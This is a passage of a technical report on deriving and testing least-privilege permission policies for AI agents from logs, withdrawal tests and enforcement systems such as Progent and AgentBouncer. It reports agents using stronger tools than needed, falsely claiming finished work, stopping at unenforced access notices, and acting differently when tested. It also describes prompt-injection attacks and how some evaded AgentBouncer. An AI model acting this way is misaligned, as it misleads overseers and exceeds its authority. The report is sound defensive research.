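The 30% figure understates the problem for an owner who derives permissions from a log. It leaves out agents that tried all three weaker tools once and then used a stronger one, although a second call to any weaker tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and counted these cases too:

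| Model | Stronger tool as first choice | Stronger tool before trying all weaker ones | Stronger tool at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
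| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The last column matters most for a log. With Kimi K2.5, a rule generator would find a stronger tool in the log for 87.3% of the scenarios, though none of the scenarios required one.

The first column shows that the models rarely began with a stronger tool. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used one in only 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. They ran this comparison only on the three smallest models, but it suggests that a short outage during the observation period could fill a log with requests for powerful tools, and that those requests would look like real needs.

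The tools and failures in these tests were artificial, and every weaker tool was guaranteed to work on the second try. Agents in use will encounter weaker tools that can't do the job. The rates also depend on the setup. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues reported 55.9%, and the rerun found 12.9%.

#### The same needs, different requests

In a paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues argue that the problem arises partly because an agent usually can't see how much authority each of its options involves. The eight-model study tested this by adding a note to each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In a second condition, the note gave only a typical response time, which was unrelated to privilege. A third condition told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors.

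For Qwen3.5-397B, the privilege notes alone reduced the use of stronger tools at any point only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Together with the instruction, they reduced it to 39.3%. For DeepSeek-v3.2, this use rose from 62.9% to 84.0% with the irrelevant notes about response times, partly because the agent less often gave up without calling any tool.

The tasks and the tools' capabilities were the same in every condition, so the agent's needs were too. Changing only the wording changed its requests. An owner who edits a tool's description during the observation period could therefore get a different policy for the same work.

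### Wrong guesses and detours

Agents also request tools that don't exist. After its first error, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool that wasn't in the scenario in 96 of the 544 scenarios without notes and in 296 with the privilege notes. Abaev and colleagues warn that a model can produce different outputs for identical inputs, which leads to incorrect or repeated tool calls.

A wrong guess is more troublesome when it matches a real file. Suppose the build-repair agent is looking for the registry settings and guesses `.registry/credentials.toml`. The file exists and holds the publishing password. The agent reads it, finds nothing useful and moves on to `config.toml`. The log now contains a successful read of a credentials file during a successful repair, and a reviewer can tell that the read was useless only from the steps that followed.

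Abaev and colleagues suggest using a minimum frequency or a manual review to leave out rare inputs. As with attacks, a minimum frequency doesn't help when the wrong guess is common, for example because many projects use that file name.

Exploration is harder to judge because it may improve the result. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise one issue in a project's tracker, finds that the issue depends on another, and decides to summarise both to give a fuller answer. The second read wasn't strictly necessary, but many users would be glad of it. A reviewer can't tell from a log entry whether the task includes the second issue.

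### Withdrawing a permission

The most direct way to find out whether the work needs a permission is to take it away, run the same tasks again and compare the results. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, automated this for the instruction files that coding agents read in a repository. In one example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the instruction file also tells it to upload an archive to another machine. The test has four steps:

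1. A language model lists the permissions that the file requests. Here they are reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the other machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions.
3. It does the task again from the same starting point, once without each permission. The instructions stay the same, so the agent still tries to upload the archive if it chooses to.
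4. The same functional tests check every result. If the renamed function works both with and without a permission, the task didn't need that permission.

Aletheia flagged all 314 instruction files that contained planted attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Each file took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of $0.22. But the planted requests had nothing to do with the programming tasks, so they are easier to rule out than requests for a registry that the agent really uses.

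The sandbox has to remove the access, not just one rule that grants it. If the agent loses permission to read a file but can still read the whole folder, it can still read the file, so a successful run doesn't show that it can work without it. Aletheia therefore compares what each pair of configurations allows before drawing a conclusion.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes an action instead of a permission. It examines skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. A skill called "deep-work" draws a chart of the user's working hours, but its instructions also include sending the report to an outside Telegram account. SkillScope deletes or disables a suspicious step, runs the task again and has a language model judge whether the user still gets what they asked for. It also checks whether the request authorised the action. By these two criteria, 6,590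 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) did too much in at least one task. SkillScope generated the tasks itself, so the figure doesn't measure how often users trigger the problem.

Deleting a step shows whether that step matters. Withdrawing a permission also lets the agent look for another way to do the task, which is closer to what will happen under enforcement.

#### Why the order matters

Aletheia tests each permission by removing it alone from the full set. This works for finding suspicious requests, but it can mislead an owner who wants to build a policy. Suppose the cache, the registry and the other repositories would each be enough for the ten repairs. The agent still succeeds when any one of them is removed, so all three appear unnecessary. If the owner then removes all three, every repair fails.

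The owner should instead keep each successful removal in place before trying the next. This leads to a minimal set, but the order determines which one:

| Order of removal | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|
| Other repositories, registry, cache | Cache |
| Other repositories, cache, registry | Registry |
| Cache, registry, other repositories | Other repositories |

It makes sense to start with the permission that could do the most damage. For ten permissions, this procedure takes ten comparisons, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

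Asking a language model which permissions are necessary would take less work. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that six leading models, given a list of sufficient permission sets, chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Working out the set without such a list seems much harder. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites results from the AuthBench test in which leading models both left out access that a task needed and granted access it didn't. A model's answer can suggest which permission to withdraw first, but the owner still has to test whether the agent needs it.

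### How many runs a withdrawal test takes

A single success without a permission proves that the agent can manage without it, but not that it will succeed as often as before. Agents sometimes fail even with every permission, so the owner has to compare completion rates with and without the permission.

Suppose the build-repair agent completes 70% of its repairs, and the owner makes 100 runs with a permission and 100 without it. If the permission makes no difference, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

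√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.065

A difference is significant at the 95% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

The test would detect a true drop of 13 points only about half the time, because chance can also make the observed drop smaller. The last column below shows how large a true drop must be for the test to detect it four times out of five.

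| Runs on each side | Observed drop that stands out | True drop that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 points | 19 points |
| 400 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 1,600 | 3 points | 5 points |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many runs. Testing six permissions with 1,600 runs each, plus 1,600 for comparison, would take 11,200 runs. An owner who makes only 100 runs, sees no clear drop and removes the permission may lose one repair in ten without noticing.

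#### Getting more from fewer runs

Testing the agent on the same tasks with and without the permission makes the comparison more sensitive, because some repairs are easy and some nearly impossible either way. Suppose that, out of 100 repairs, the agent completes 58 both ways, 12 only with the permission, 2 only without it and 28 neither way. Completion falls from 70% to 60% without the permission, which wouldn't stand out if the two conditions used separate sets of tasks. An exact McNemar test uses only the 14 repairs with different outcomes. If the permission made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.3%. Parkinson and colleagues used this test to compare their conditions.

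A test on ordinary work would hardly ever detect a rare need. If only one repair in fifty needs a permission, withdrawing it lowers the completion rate by at most 2 points. The owner can instead repeat the repair in which the agent used the permission. If the agent normally completes that repair 70% of the time, four failures in a row without the permission would happen only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴) if the permission made no difference. This method requires restoring the repository, the cache and the original error to their earlier state, and it can't test needs that have never come up.

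### Need depends on the performance the owner accepts

A route with fewer permissions may be slower, more expensive or less reliable. An owner could reasonably object that an agent "needs" the registry if repairs take twice as long without it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar conflict between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting it to least privilege.

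The definition of a sufficient set can take this into account. A set is sufficient at level *q* if the agent completes at least the share *q* of its tasks with it, within agreed limits on time and cost. Suppose long tests had given these results for the build-repair agent:

| Source of libraries | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Cache only | 66% | 9 minutes |
| Registry only | 70% | 4 minutes |
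| Both | 71% | 4 minutes |

If the owner accepts 65%, the cache is sufficient and registry access is an excess permission. If the owner requires 70%, or an average below five minutes, the agent needs the registry. The owner should decide this before seeing the results, because any small loss is easy to call unacceptable afterwards. Distinguishing 66% from 70% would take roughly 1,000 runs in each condition.

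In the eight-model study, Qwen3.5-397B used stronger tools in about half as many scenarios when it had both the privilege notes and the instruction, but its completion rate fell from 96.0% to 90.4%. Many owners would accept that loss to keep an agent from using a tool that can overwrite every company directory, but they might not if the tool only reads a few extra records.

*Permission Denied* (2026) describes a way to measure the trade-off for coding agents. Its framework, Boundary-Bench, runs existing programming tests under increasingly strict limits on network access, files and system privileges, then compares success and cost with unrestricted runs. The limits also apply to every program the agent starts. Setup and grading run outside them, so a restriction can't cause a failure just by blocking the grader.

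The result of the withdrawal test also depends on what counts as success. If the tests only check that a build works, a build that uses an old library from the cache may pass even though the library has a security flaw that is fixed in the registry's current version. Registry access would then appear unnecessary. If the tests also checked the library's version, the access could appear necessary, unless somebody keeps the cache up to date.

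## How an agent's requests change once denials are enforced

A withdrawal test removes the permission, but log-only mode leaves it in place. When the agent requests a library from the registry, it gets the library and carries on, with no signal that the request was logged as a would-be denial. A log-only rule never changes what the caller experiences, as AWS guarantees for AgentCore, so the log shows only what the agent does under the old policy, while the owner needs to know what it will do once the new policy is enforced.

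### What carries over from the log

If an agent does the same repair once in log-only mode and once under enforcement, and the model makes the same random choices both times, the two runs are identical until the first request that the candidate policy doesn't allow, because the agent has received the same answers up to that point. If the agent never makes such a request, the runs are identical to the end.

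If a run had no would-be denials, enforcement would not have changed it. After 300 such runs, the upper limit of 1% also applies to the share of enforced runs that will meet a denial, but only while the tasks, the model and the agent's information about its limits stay the same.

If some runs contain would-be denials, the log is enough to bound the possible damage but not to predict it. Suppose that the agent completes 70 of 100 repairs, and that 8 of the 100 runs, including 6 of the completed ones, contain would-be denials. Enforcement would not change the other 92 runs, which include 64 completed repairs. The 8 affected runs could all fail or all succeed, so the completion rate under enforcement would be between 64% and 72%. (It could rise if a denial made the agent abandon an unproductive approach.) The number of would-be denials within the 8 runs doesn't narrow this range.

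### Reactions to a denial

Suppose the build-repair agent's policy already excludes the home directory and other repositories, and the owner now removes the package registry too. When the agent tries to fetch a library, the system blocks the request instead of only logging a denial.

| Reaction | What the agent might do next | Denials | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another route | Take the library from the local cache | 1 | Succeeds |
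| Retrying | Request the same library eleven more times until its time runs out | 12 | Fails |
| Giving up | Report that it can't get the library | 1 | Fails |
| New requests | Search the home directory for another server's address, then try another repository | 3 | Fails, unless the agent finds a permitted route |

In log-only mode, all four runs would have logged the same single entry, a fetch from the registry. The new requests in the last row would not have appeared, because the fetch would have succeeded. Enforcement can also lead to new requests from programs with fixed code.

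The agent might also comply with the policy but do worse work, for example by removing the feature that uses the library and the test for that feature. The build would then pass without another denial.

Developers reported in 2026 that restricted agents look for other routes. Anthropic writes that when auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions eventually triggers a permission prompt. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* puts the limit at three blocks in a row or twenty in total. An agent working overnight might then wait until morning for an answer, a delay that wouldn't show up in log-only mode.

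### Why the number of denials doesn't predict failures

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) compared several defences for coding agents on 85 real problems from GitHub projects, using hidden tests to check each solution. The runs below contained no attacks, so every denial interrupted ordinary work. Without any defence, the agent solved about 71% of the problems.

| Defence | Tool calls with a denial | Tool calls that failed because of the defence | Problems solved |
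|---|---|---|---|
| Drift (checks calls against a plan) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel (stops processes after a suspicious event) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer (a language model judges system calls) | 3.4% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| AgentSpec (handwritten rules) | 25.9% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed allow rules alone | 45.7% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool (a classifier judges each call) | 71.6% | 71.6% | 1.2% |

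With 85 problems, the differences among the first four rows could be due to chance, but the gap between AgentSpec and the fixed allow rules is far too large for chance to explain. AgentSpec made almost twice as many calls fail as the fixed rules did, yet the agent solved nearly eight times as many problems.

The results differed because the two defences blocked different actions. The fixed rules stopped the agent from writing to source files or creating the file with its final solution, and it had no good substitute for either. After repeated failures, it often stopped calling tools. AgentSpec refused every command that ran Python, so the agent could still write a solution but mostly couldn't test it. The completion rate of 63.5% doesn't reflect this reduction in testing.

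Many denials did no harm. In the runs with attacks, 79% of AgentBouncer's mistaken denials were for `/etc/passwd`, which commands such as `ls` open to look up user names. If `ls` can't open it, it prints numbers instead. With AgentSentinel, mistaken denials made calls fail, but the agent recovered by retrying.

A single denial can also stop everything that follows. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for an agent's tools. One draft rule for a shop's customer-service agent blocked certain tools until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that the agent uses to identify customers. The system repaired the rule by removing those two tools from it. The same mistake appeared in 4 of 53 candidate rules for the shop.

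In log-only mode, the faulty rule would probably have produced only one or two would-be denials per conversation, because the lookup would have succeeded and satisfied the rule for all later calls. Under enforcement, the agent would never have got past the first step.

In another case in *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking the customer. The policy required a confirmation immediately before every change, and the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation, so the gate blocked the retry. The agent then transferred the customer to a human and cited the rule. In log-only mode, the retry would have reached the booking system, and the log would have shown a would-be denial but no transfer.

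### Shortages that leave no denial

A low number of denials can also be misleading after enforcement begins. An agent may stop requesting access it expects to be denied, so no denial appears in the log.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had to check the free disk space on a server. When they connected, they saw a notice denying them access, but nothing enforced it. All the agents stopped without doing the check, though all of them completed it when there was no notice. When the instructions said the server's owner had authorised the check, the most capable model went ahead, but Claude Code agents still stopped because they gave the notice more weight than the claim in their instructions. This was one small task, and the models included OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But an agent that stops at the notice never sends the disk command,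 so a rule against that command would have nothing to deny.

Hiding a tool has the same effect. Agents often find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets them ask a server for a list. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the gateway leaves out of this list any tool the policy would never let the caller use. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* presents this as a protection, since an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists.

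The protection also removes evidence. Suppose the registry is a tool behind such a gateway, and a new log-only rule forbids all use of it. The agent still sees the tool, and the log might show 70 flips in 100 runs. When the owner makes the rule active, the tool disappears from the list, and the number of denials falls to zero no matter how many repairs fail because a library is missing.

A rule that forbids only some uses of a tool still produces denials. The gateway lists the tools before the agent calls them, so it can't check the details of each call and keeps every tool for which some call could be allowed. If the agent may read its own repository but no others, the reading tool stays on the list, and attempts to read other repositories are denied. However, AWS notes that the gateway always allows MCP resources, which are documents and data that a server offers for reading, regardless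 of the policy. If a server also offered the other repositories' files as resources, the agent could read them without a denial.

The wording of a denial may also affect the agent's later requests. AgentCore returns a message that the call was "not allowed due to policy enforcement". An agent that reads this may avoid the tool for the rest of the run, so the log may show only one denial even if the agent needed the tool several times. A bare "permission denied" looks more like a fault, so the agent may retry.

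Telling agents about limits sometimes only postpones a request. In the eight-model study, Parkinson and colleagues found that showing agents each tool's privilege reduced early use of stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models it mainly delayed that use until the agent had tried the standard tools. These later requests might not appear in a log of short runs.

The owner therefore has to check the results of the work for signs of missing permissions and can't rely on the agent's own account. The grading rules in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, distinguish an agent that admits it lacks a tool from one that works around the gap or claims to have finished without mentioning it. An owner who used the agent's closing message to count repairs would count the false claim as a success.

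### Logs that no longer fit the agent

A log describes one combination of model, instructions and tools, and a change to any of them can make it out of date.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested what agents do when a tool call times out. The agent can't tell whether the service carried out the request, so a retry might do the same thing twice. The agent can retry safely by resending the original idempotency key, a code that the service uses to recognise a repeated request. Liu, Liu and Lu added a second, unneeded key and changed only its description. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the description was "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was "Alternative key string". Further rewordings gave a similar gap, 27 of 120 against 113 of 120.

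Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, reused the correct key in all 40 decisions. But in another test, where the service's guarantees were unclear, Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first. The study used four artificial programming tasks, and the effect of the order came mainly from two of them, so the exact numbers won't apply to other work. Still, an owner can't assume a change of wording is harmless because it didn't affect another model.

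Changing the model can greatly affect how often denials occur. When Joos and Pradel replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the share of harmless tool calls that triggered a denial fell from 3.4% to 0.35%. They changed both the agent's model and the model that judged its requests, so the agent's behaviour may explain only part of the fall.

The owner should save the model version, the instructions and the tool list with every log to make it clear when a new observation period is due. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a log from an obviously artificial environment may not represent their behaviour in ordinary work.

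### Discovery estimates when the sampler adapts

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, and software testers have studied what happens when this assumption fails. A greybox fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new parts of a program and varies them, so each discovery changes what it tries next, whereas a blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without this feedback.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimates designed for blackbox fuzzers systematically and substantially understate the risk that a greybox fuzzer will still find an error, because the greybox fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns. A tester who relied on these estimates might stop a campaign that needed to run many times longer to reach the intended level of risk. These findings are less reassuring than those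 of Böhme's 2018 study.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, define this adaptive bias as a difference in the rate of discovery. If *S*ₐ(*n*) is the number of program parts that the adaptive fuzzer has found after *n* inputs, and *S*ᵣ(*n*) the number that a random one has found, then

bias at step *n* = [*S*ₐ(*n* + 1) − *S*ₐ(*n*)] − [*S*ᵣ(*n* + 1) − *S*ᵣ(*n*)]

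Böhme and his co-authors found that the bias shrinks as a campaign goes on. Others have suggested that it becomes negligible once the number of parts found exactly once equals the number found exactly twice. Attanayake and colleagues have published a plan to test this and think the bias may stop shrinking or grow again.

It may also be possible to correct for the bias. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues take short stretches of a campaign, during which the fuzzer changes little, and shuffle the inputs within each stretch. They then make an estimate for each stretch and extend the trend. For four of five programs, their error in predicting the future discovery rate was at most a tenth of that of an existing method that ignores adaptation.

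The warning also applies to agents, because an agent that reacts to denials breaks the same assumption. The direction of the bias may differ, though, because an agent adapts to finish its task rather than to find new paths, as a fuzzer does. After a denial, an agent might request several new things or give up and request nothing. Liyanage and colleagues note that even in fuzzing, adaptation can make estimates too high or too low.

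The timing also differs, because the agent's behaviour changes in one jump when enforcement begins. Before then, if the agent starts each run without any memory of earlier ones, its log-only runs can be independent of each other, however much it adapts within a run. The Good-Turing estimate counts whole runs, so it can still be sound for the old policy, though it may not be if the agent keeps notes between runs. Shuffling short stretches of the log can't correct for the jump, because no stretch comes from the new policy. An estimate of 0.06 new permissions per run therefore doesn't apply to runs after the jump, and the owner has to start a new count under enforcement.

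### Enforcing on a random share of runs

The owner can measure the effect of enforcement directly by dividing the runs at random. In one group, the system enforces the candidate policy. In the other, it keeps enforcing the old policy and only logs the candidate's denials. Random assignment matters because an owner who picked the runs by hand might start with the easy repairs. The owner then compares

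- the share of repairs completed, using the same tests for both groups
- the retries, and the time and money they cost
- the permissions that agents requested only under enforcement.

Even a small share of enforced runs can be informative on a busy system. Suppose the agents make 10,000 runs a day and the owner enforces the policy on 5% of them. With a normal completion rate of 70%, comparing one day's 500 enforced runs with its 9,500 log-only runs would be enough to detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. If enforcement lowered completion by 10 points, the test would cause about 50 extra repairs that day, compared with 1,000 if the policy were enforced on every run.

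#### Comparing only the affected runs

Comparing only the runs that reach a denial is fairer and more sensitive. Both groups run under the same conditions until that point, so the affected runs are comparable. Suppose again that 8% of runs reach a denial and that the agent normally completes 75% of those. If enforcement lowers this to 40%, the overall completion rate falls by only 2.8 points, from 70% to 67.2%.

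The owner would need about 4,300 runs in each group to detect the overall fall four times out of five. Detecting the fall among the affected runs would take about 28 affected runs in each group, or about 350 runs in total per group. But if the policy hides tools or the owner tells the agent about the new limits, the groups differ from the start, and the owner has to compare all the runs.

If the owner tells the agent about its limits and enforces them at the same time, comparing two groups can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of enforcement. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues outline a test with four conditions: no information, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible privilege costs without enforcement, and visible costs with an enforced budget. The difference between the last two would show what enforcement adds.

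#### Keeping the groups separate

Runs in the two groups can affect each other through shared resources. If both groups use the same package cache, the log-only runs will keep filling it with libraries from the registry, and the enforced runs can use those libraries. Losing the registry will then look less harmful than it is, because once the owner enforces the policy everywhere, nothing refills the cache and repairs begin to fail. Each group therefore needs its own cache. If an agent fails a repair in one group and someone retries the repair in the other, only the first attempt should count.

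#### Actions that nobody can undo

The log-only group can still do everything the old policy allows, so the owner should block actions that can't be undone in both groups. For the build-repair agent, these might include reading the access keys and publishing a package. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so limiting how long an agent holds a permission may not prevent it. They recommend prohibiting such permissions or requiring approval for each use.

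With AgentCore, an owner could enforce the same prohibitions on two gateways and the new rule on only one of them. This test can't measure how much work the shared prohibitions prevent, but the owner doesn't intend to lift them anyway.

### Why replaying old logs is not enough

Checking the requests in recorded runs against the new policy takes less work than running the agent with denials enforced. This check can correctly find the first request in each run that the policy would deny, but its results after that point may be wrong. Suppose the agent fetched a library from the registry in step 4 of a recorded repair and ran the tests in step 5. If the fetch had been denied, the agent would have had no library to test in step 5. The recording can't show whether the agent would have turned to the cache instead, because it never had to make that choice.

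Replaying an agent's recorded requests does work for changes that don't alter the answers the agent receives. Joos and Pradel used replay to estimate how often AgentBouncer would consult its language model without its fixed rules and stored decisions, and got 28,164 times per problem instead of 7.8. If the model made the same decisions as the rules, the agent would receive the same answers, so its recorded requests would still be valid.

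Parkinson and colleagues also suggest replaying recorded runs to choose the costs and budgets in their system. This could give reasonable starting values, but the system shows those costs to the agent so that it will choose different actions. If that works, the recordings no longer describe what the agent would do.

Replay is most useful for narrowing down candidate policies. An owner with twenty candidates could check them all against the same recordings, discard those that would deny something in half the runs, and test the best two or three on live work.

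## Granting permissions by task instead of by past use

A policy learned from logs can go out of date whenever the agent's work, model or tools change, and the owner then has to observe the agent again. Some newer systems instead decide on permissions while the agent works. Progent generates a policy for each task, AgentBouncer evaluates individual requests, and elastic least privilege grants permissions for minutes at a time. These systems don't need an observation period before enforcement, but each still produces a log that the owner can use.

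### Progent: a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls. When the user sets a task, a language model uses the request and the list of tools to write a policy for that task. The model hasn't yet received any outside content, so instructions planted in an email or web page can't influence this first policy. The details and results below come from the paper's May 2026 version.

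#### The rules

Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the values that the agent passes to it. In simplified notation, a policy for one of the build-repair agent's tasks might be:

```
allow  edit_file      when path starts with "src/"
allow  run_tests
allow  fetch_package  when name is "libyaml"
forbid edit_file      when path ends with ".key"
```

Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent a message with the reason for the denial and an instruction to try something else. The researchers mostly used the last option.

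#### Narrowing and widening

A user's request often doesn't reveal everything the task needs. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model proposes allowing the tools for this. That widens the policy, so it needs approval.
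3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing the agent to send email, that is another widening, which the approver can refuse.

Z3, the solver that ActGov also uses, decides which changes count as widening. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

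*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change counts as a widening, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. Progent makes this comparison without a language model, so planted text can't cause it to treat a widening as a narrowing. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink. They may still be too broad if the first policy was, or if somebody approved a bad change.

#### Results

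On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of agent tasks with planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These tests used GPT-4o, an older model, as both the agent and the policy writer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent's model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

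For the main results, the researchers assumed a careless approver who accepts every widening of the policy. When they kept the first policy unchanged throughout each AgentDojo task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded with manual approval, but the researchers assumed a person who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject an attacker's address. Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that many users are less careful than that.

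In the AgentDojo test, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. That figure isn't a reliable guide to other work, because a fixed policy in the test already allowed non-sensitive tools that only read information. If the build-repair agent also needed approval to read other repositories, it would probably ask more often.

*Progent* also reports that attacks aimed at the policy writer, such as planted text telling it to allow every tool, raised the attacks' success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which appeared two months before Progent's current version, criticises Progent's updates for relying on the wording of instructions to a model. It recommends evaluating the updates with a separate model isolated from the agent's own. The solver check partly addresses this criticism, since a misled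 model can't widen the policy unnoticed, but it helps much less if the owner approves every widening automatically.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs. For example, planted text might persuade a travel-booking agent to choose the attacker's hotel over a better one. The researchers left two such attacks out of the AgentDojo test.

#### Templates written by people

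For repeated work, a person can write a policy template for each kind of task in advance. Silverlock proposes this in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. A template for a nightly finance job might let an agent fetch a payment report, read two ledgers, contact the payment company's support desk and post a summary to one channel.

The agent's permissions can only shrink during a task. In the finance example, it loses access to the support desk before it sees the report, so it can't follow a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case. This design is stricter than Progent, which lets permissions widen during a task. But if the agent unexpectedly needs more access, the work is interrupted because it needs a newly authorised task.

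With either approach, the log shows where the starting policy was wrong. If users approve registry access in most build repairs, the first policy for a repair is probably too narrow. The owner could add registry access to the template for later repairs without giving the agent permanent access.

### AgentBouncer: a decision on each request

Progent can check the call to a tool but not what the tool then does. In one attack that Joos and Pradel tested, a tool called `validate_patch` checked a code change as advertised and then secretly deleted `/etc/gshadow`, the Linux file that holds group passwords. A rule that allows the tool would also allow the deletion.

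AgentBouncer therefore intercepts system calls. It uses seccomp to hold each relevant call until it has decided whether to let the call through. A separate proxy handles web requests, so AgentBouncer can see the full address and the data that the agent is sending. It decides in this order:

1. If it has already judged the same request during this run, it reuses the decision.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a rule in a preset profile. The profile contains 60 allow rules for common needs, such as running system programs and loading shared libraries.
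3. If no preset rule applies, it checks whether an earlier approval covers the whole folder.
4. If not, it asks a language model.

The model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the requested access. It judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request even if the task requires it. If the need is unclear, it should allow the request only if it is confident the request is safe.

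The same request can therefore be allowed in one task and denied in another. The file `~/.bashrc` contains commands that run when the user opens a terminal. Adding a line to it makes sense if the task is to change the terminal's settings, but not if the task is to update a project's documentation. A standing policy based only on the file and the operation would treat both requests alike.

#### Stored decisions

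When the model allows a request, it can extend the approval to a parent folder. For instance, if a test writes one file to a temporary folder, the model can allow later writes anywhere in that folder. AgentBouncer discards these decisions at the end of the run.

The preset profile settled 96.7% of requests and stored decisions settled nearly all the rest, so the model rarely had to judge one. Joos and Pradel based the profile partly on system calls they had observed while running a coding agent, so past use helps decide most requests even in this system.

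#### Results

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent, which made 340 attacks. Without protection, 99.41% succeeded. With AgentBouncer, 10.59% did, or 36 attacks:

| How the attack reached the agent | Successful attacks out of 85 |
|---|---|
| Instructions planted in the task description | 11 |
| A malicious tool | 6 |
| A planted script and an instruction to run it | 13 |
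| Malicious code in the repository | 6 |

In the earlier comparison of defences, AgentBouncer hardly affected the agent's success at ordinary work. The agent solved 72.94% of the problems with it and 71.47% without it, and it caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. It added an average of $0.0036 and 47 seconds to each task, compared with the minute or so that the unprotected agent took. At 10,000 repairs a day, that would add $36 and about 130 hours of running time daily, though many repairs could run in parallel.

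#### The attacks that succeeded

Most of the 36 successful attacks did something that didn't look clearly harmful in isolation, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere, so the remaining 10.59% doesn't mean that a tenth of attempts to destroy or steal data succeeded.

The figure can also understate the risk from a determined attacker. The attacks fell into 17 categories, but all 36 successes came from six of them, where 30% of the 120 attacks succeeded. An attacker who knew this would choose actions from those six. One of them was writing malicious code to `~/.bashrc`, which worked in 5 of 20 attempts because the model was given the request to write but not the text to be written.

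Two attacks succeeded because AgentBouncer had extended an earlier approval too far. In one, the model had allowed a harmless read of processor information and applied that approval to the whole `/sys` folder. A malicious tool could then read a kernel setting there without the model checking the request.

#### When the model is wrong

If the model wrongly allows a request, the action takes effect immediately, and the same request will succeed for the rest of the run. If it wrongly refuses one, the tool gets a permission error, and repeating the request fails again because AgentBouncer has stored the refusal. Many tools can continue after the error, and the agent receives a note about what AgentBouncer blocked.

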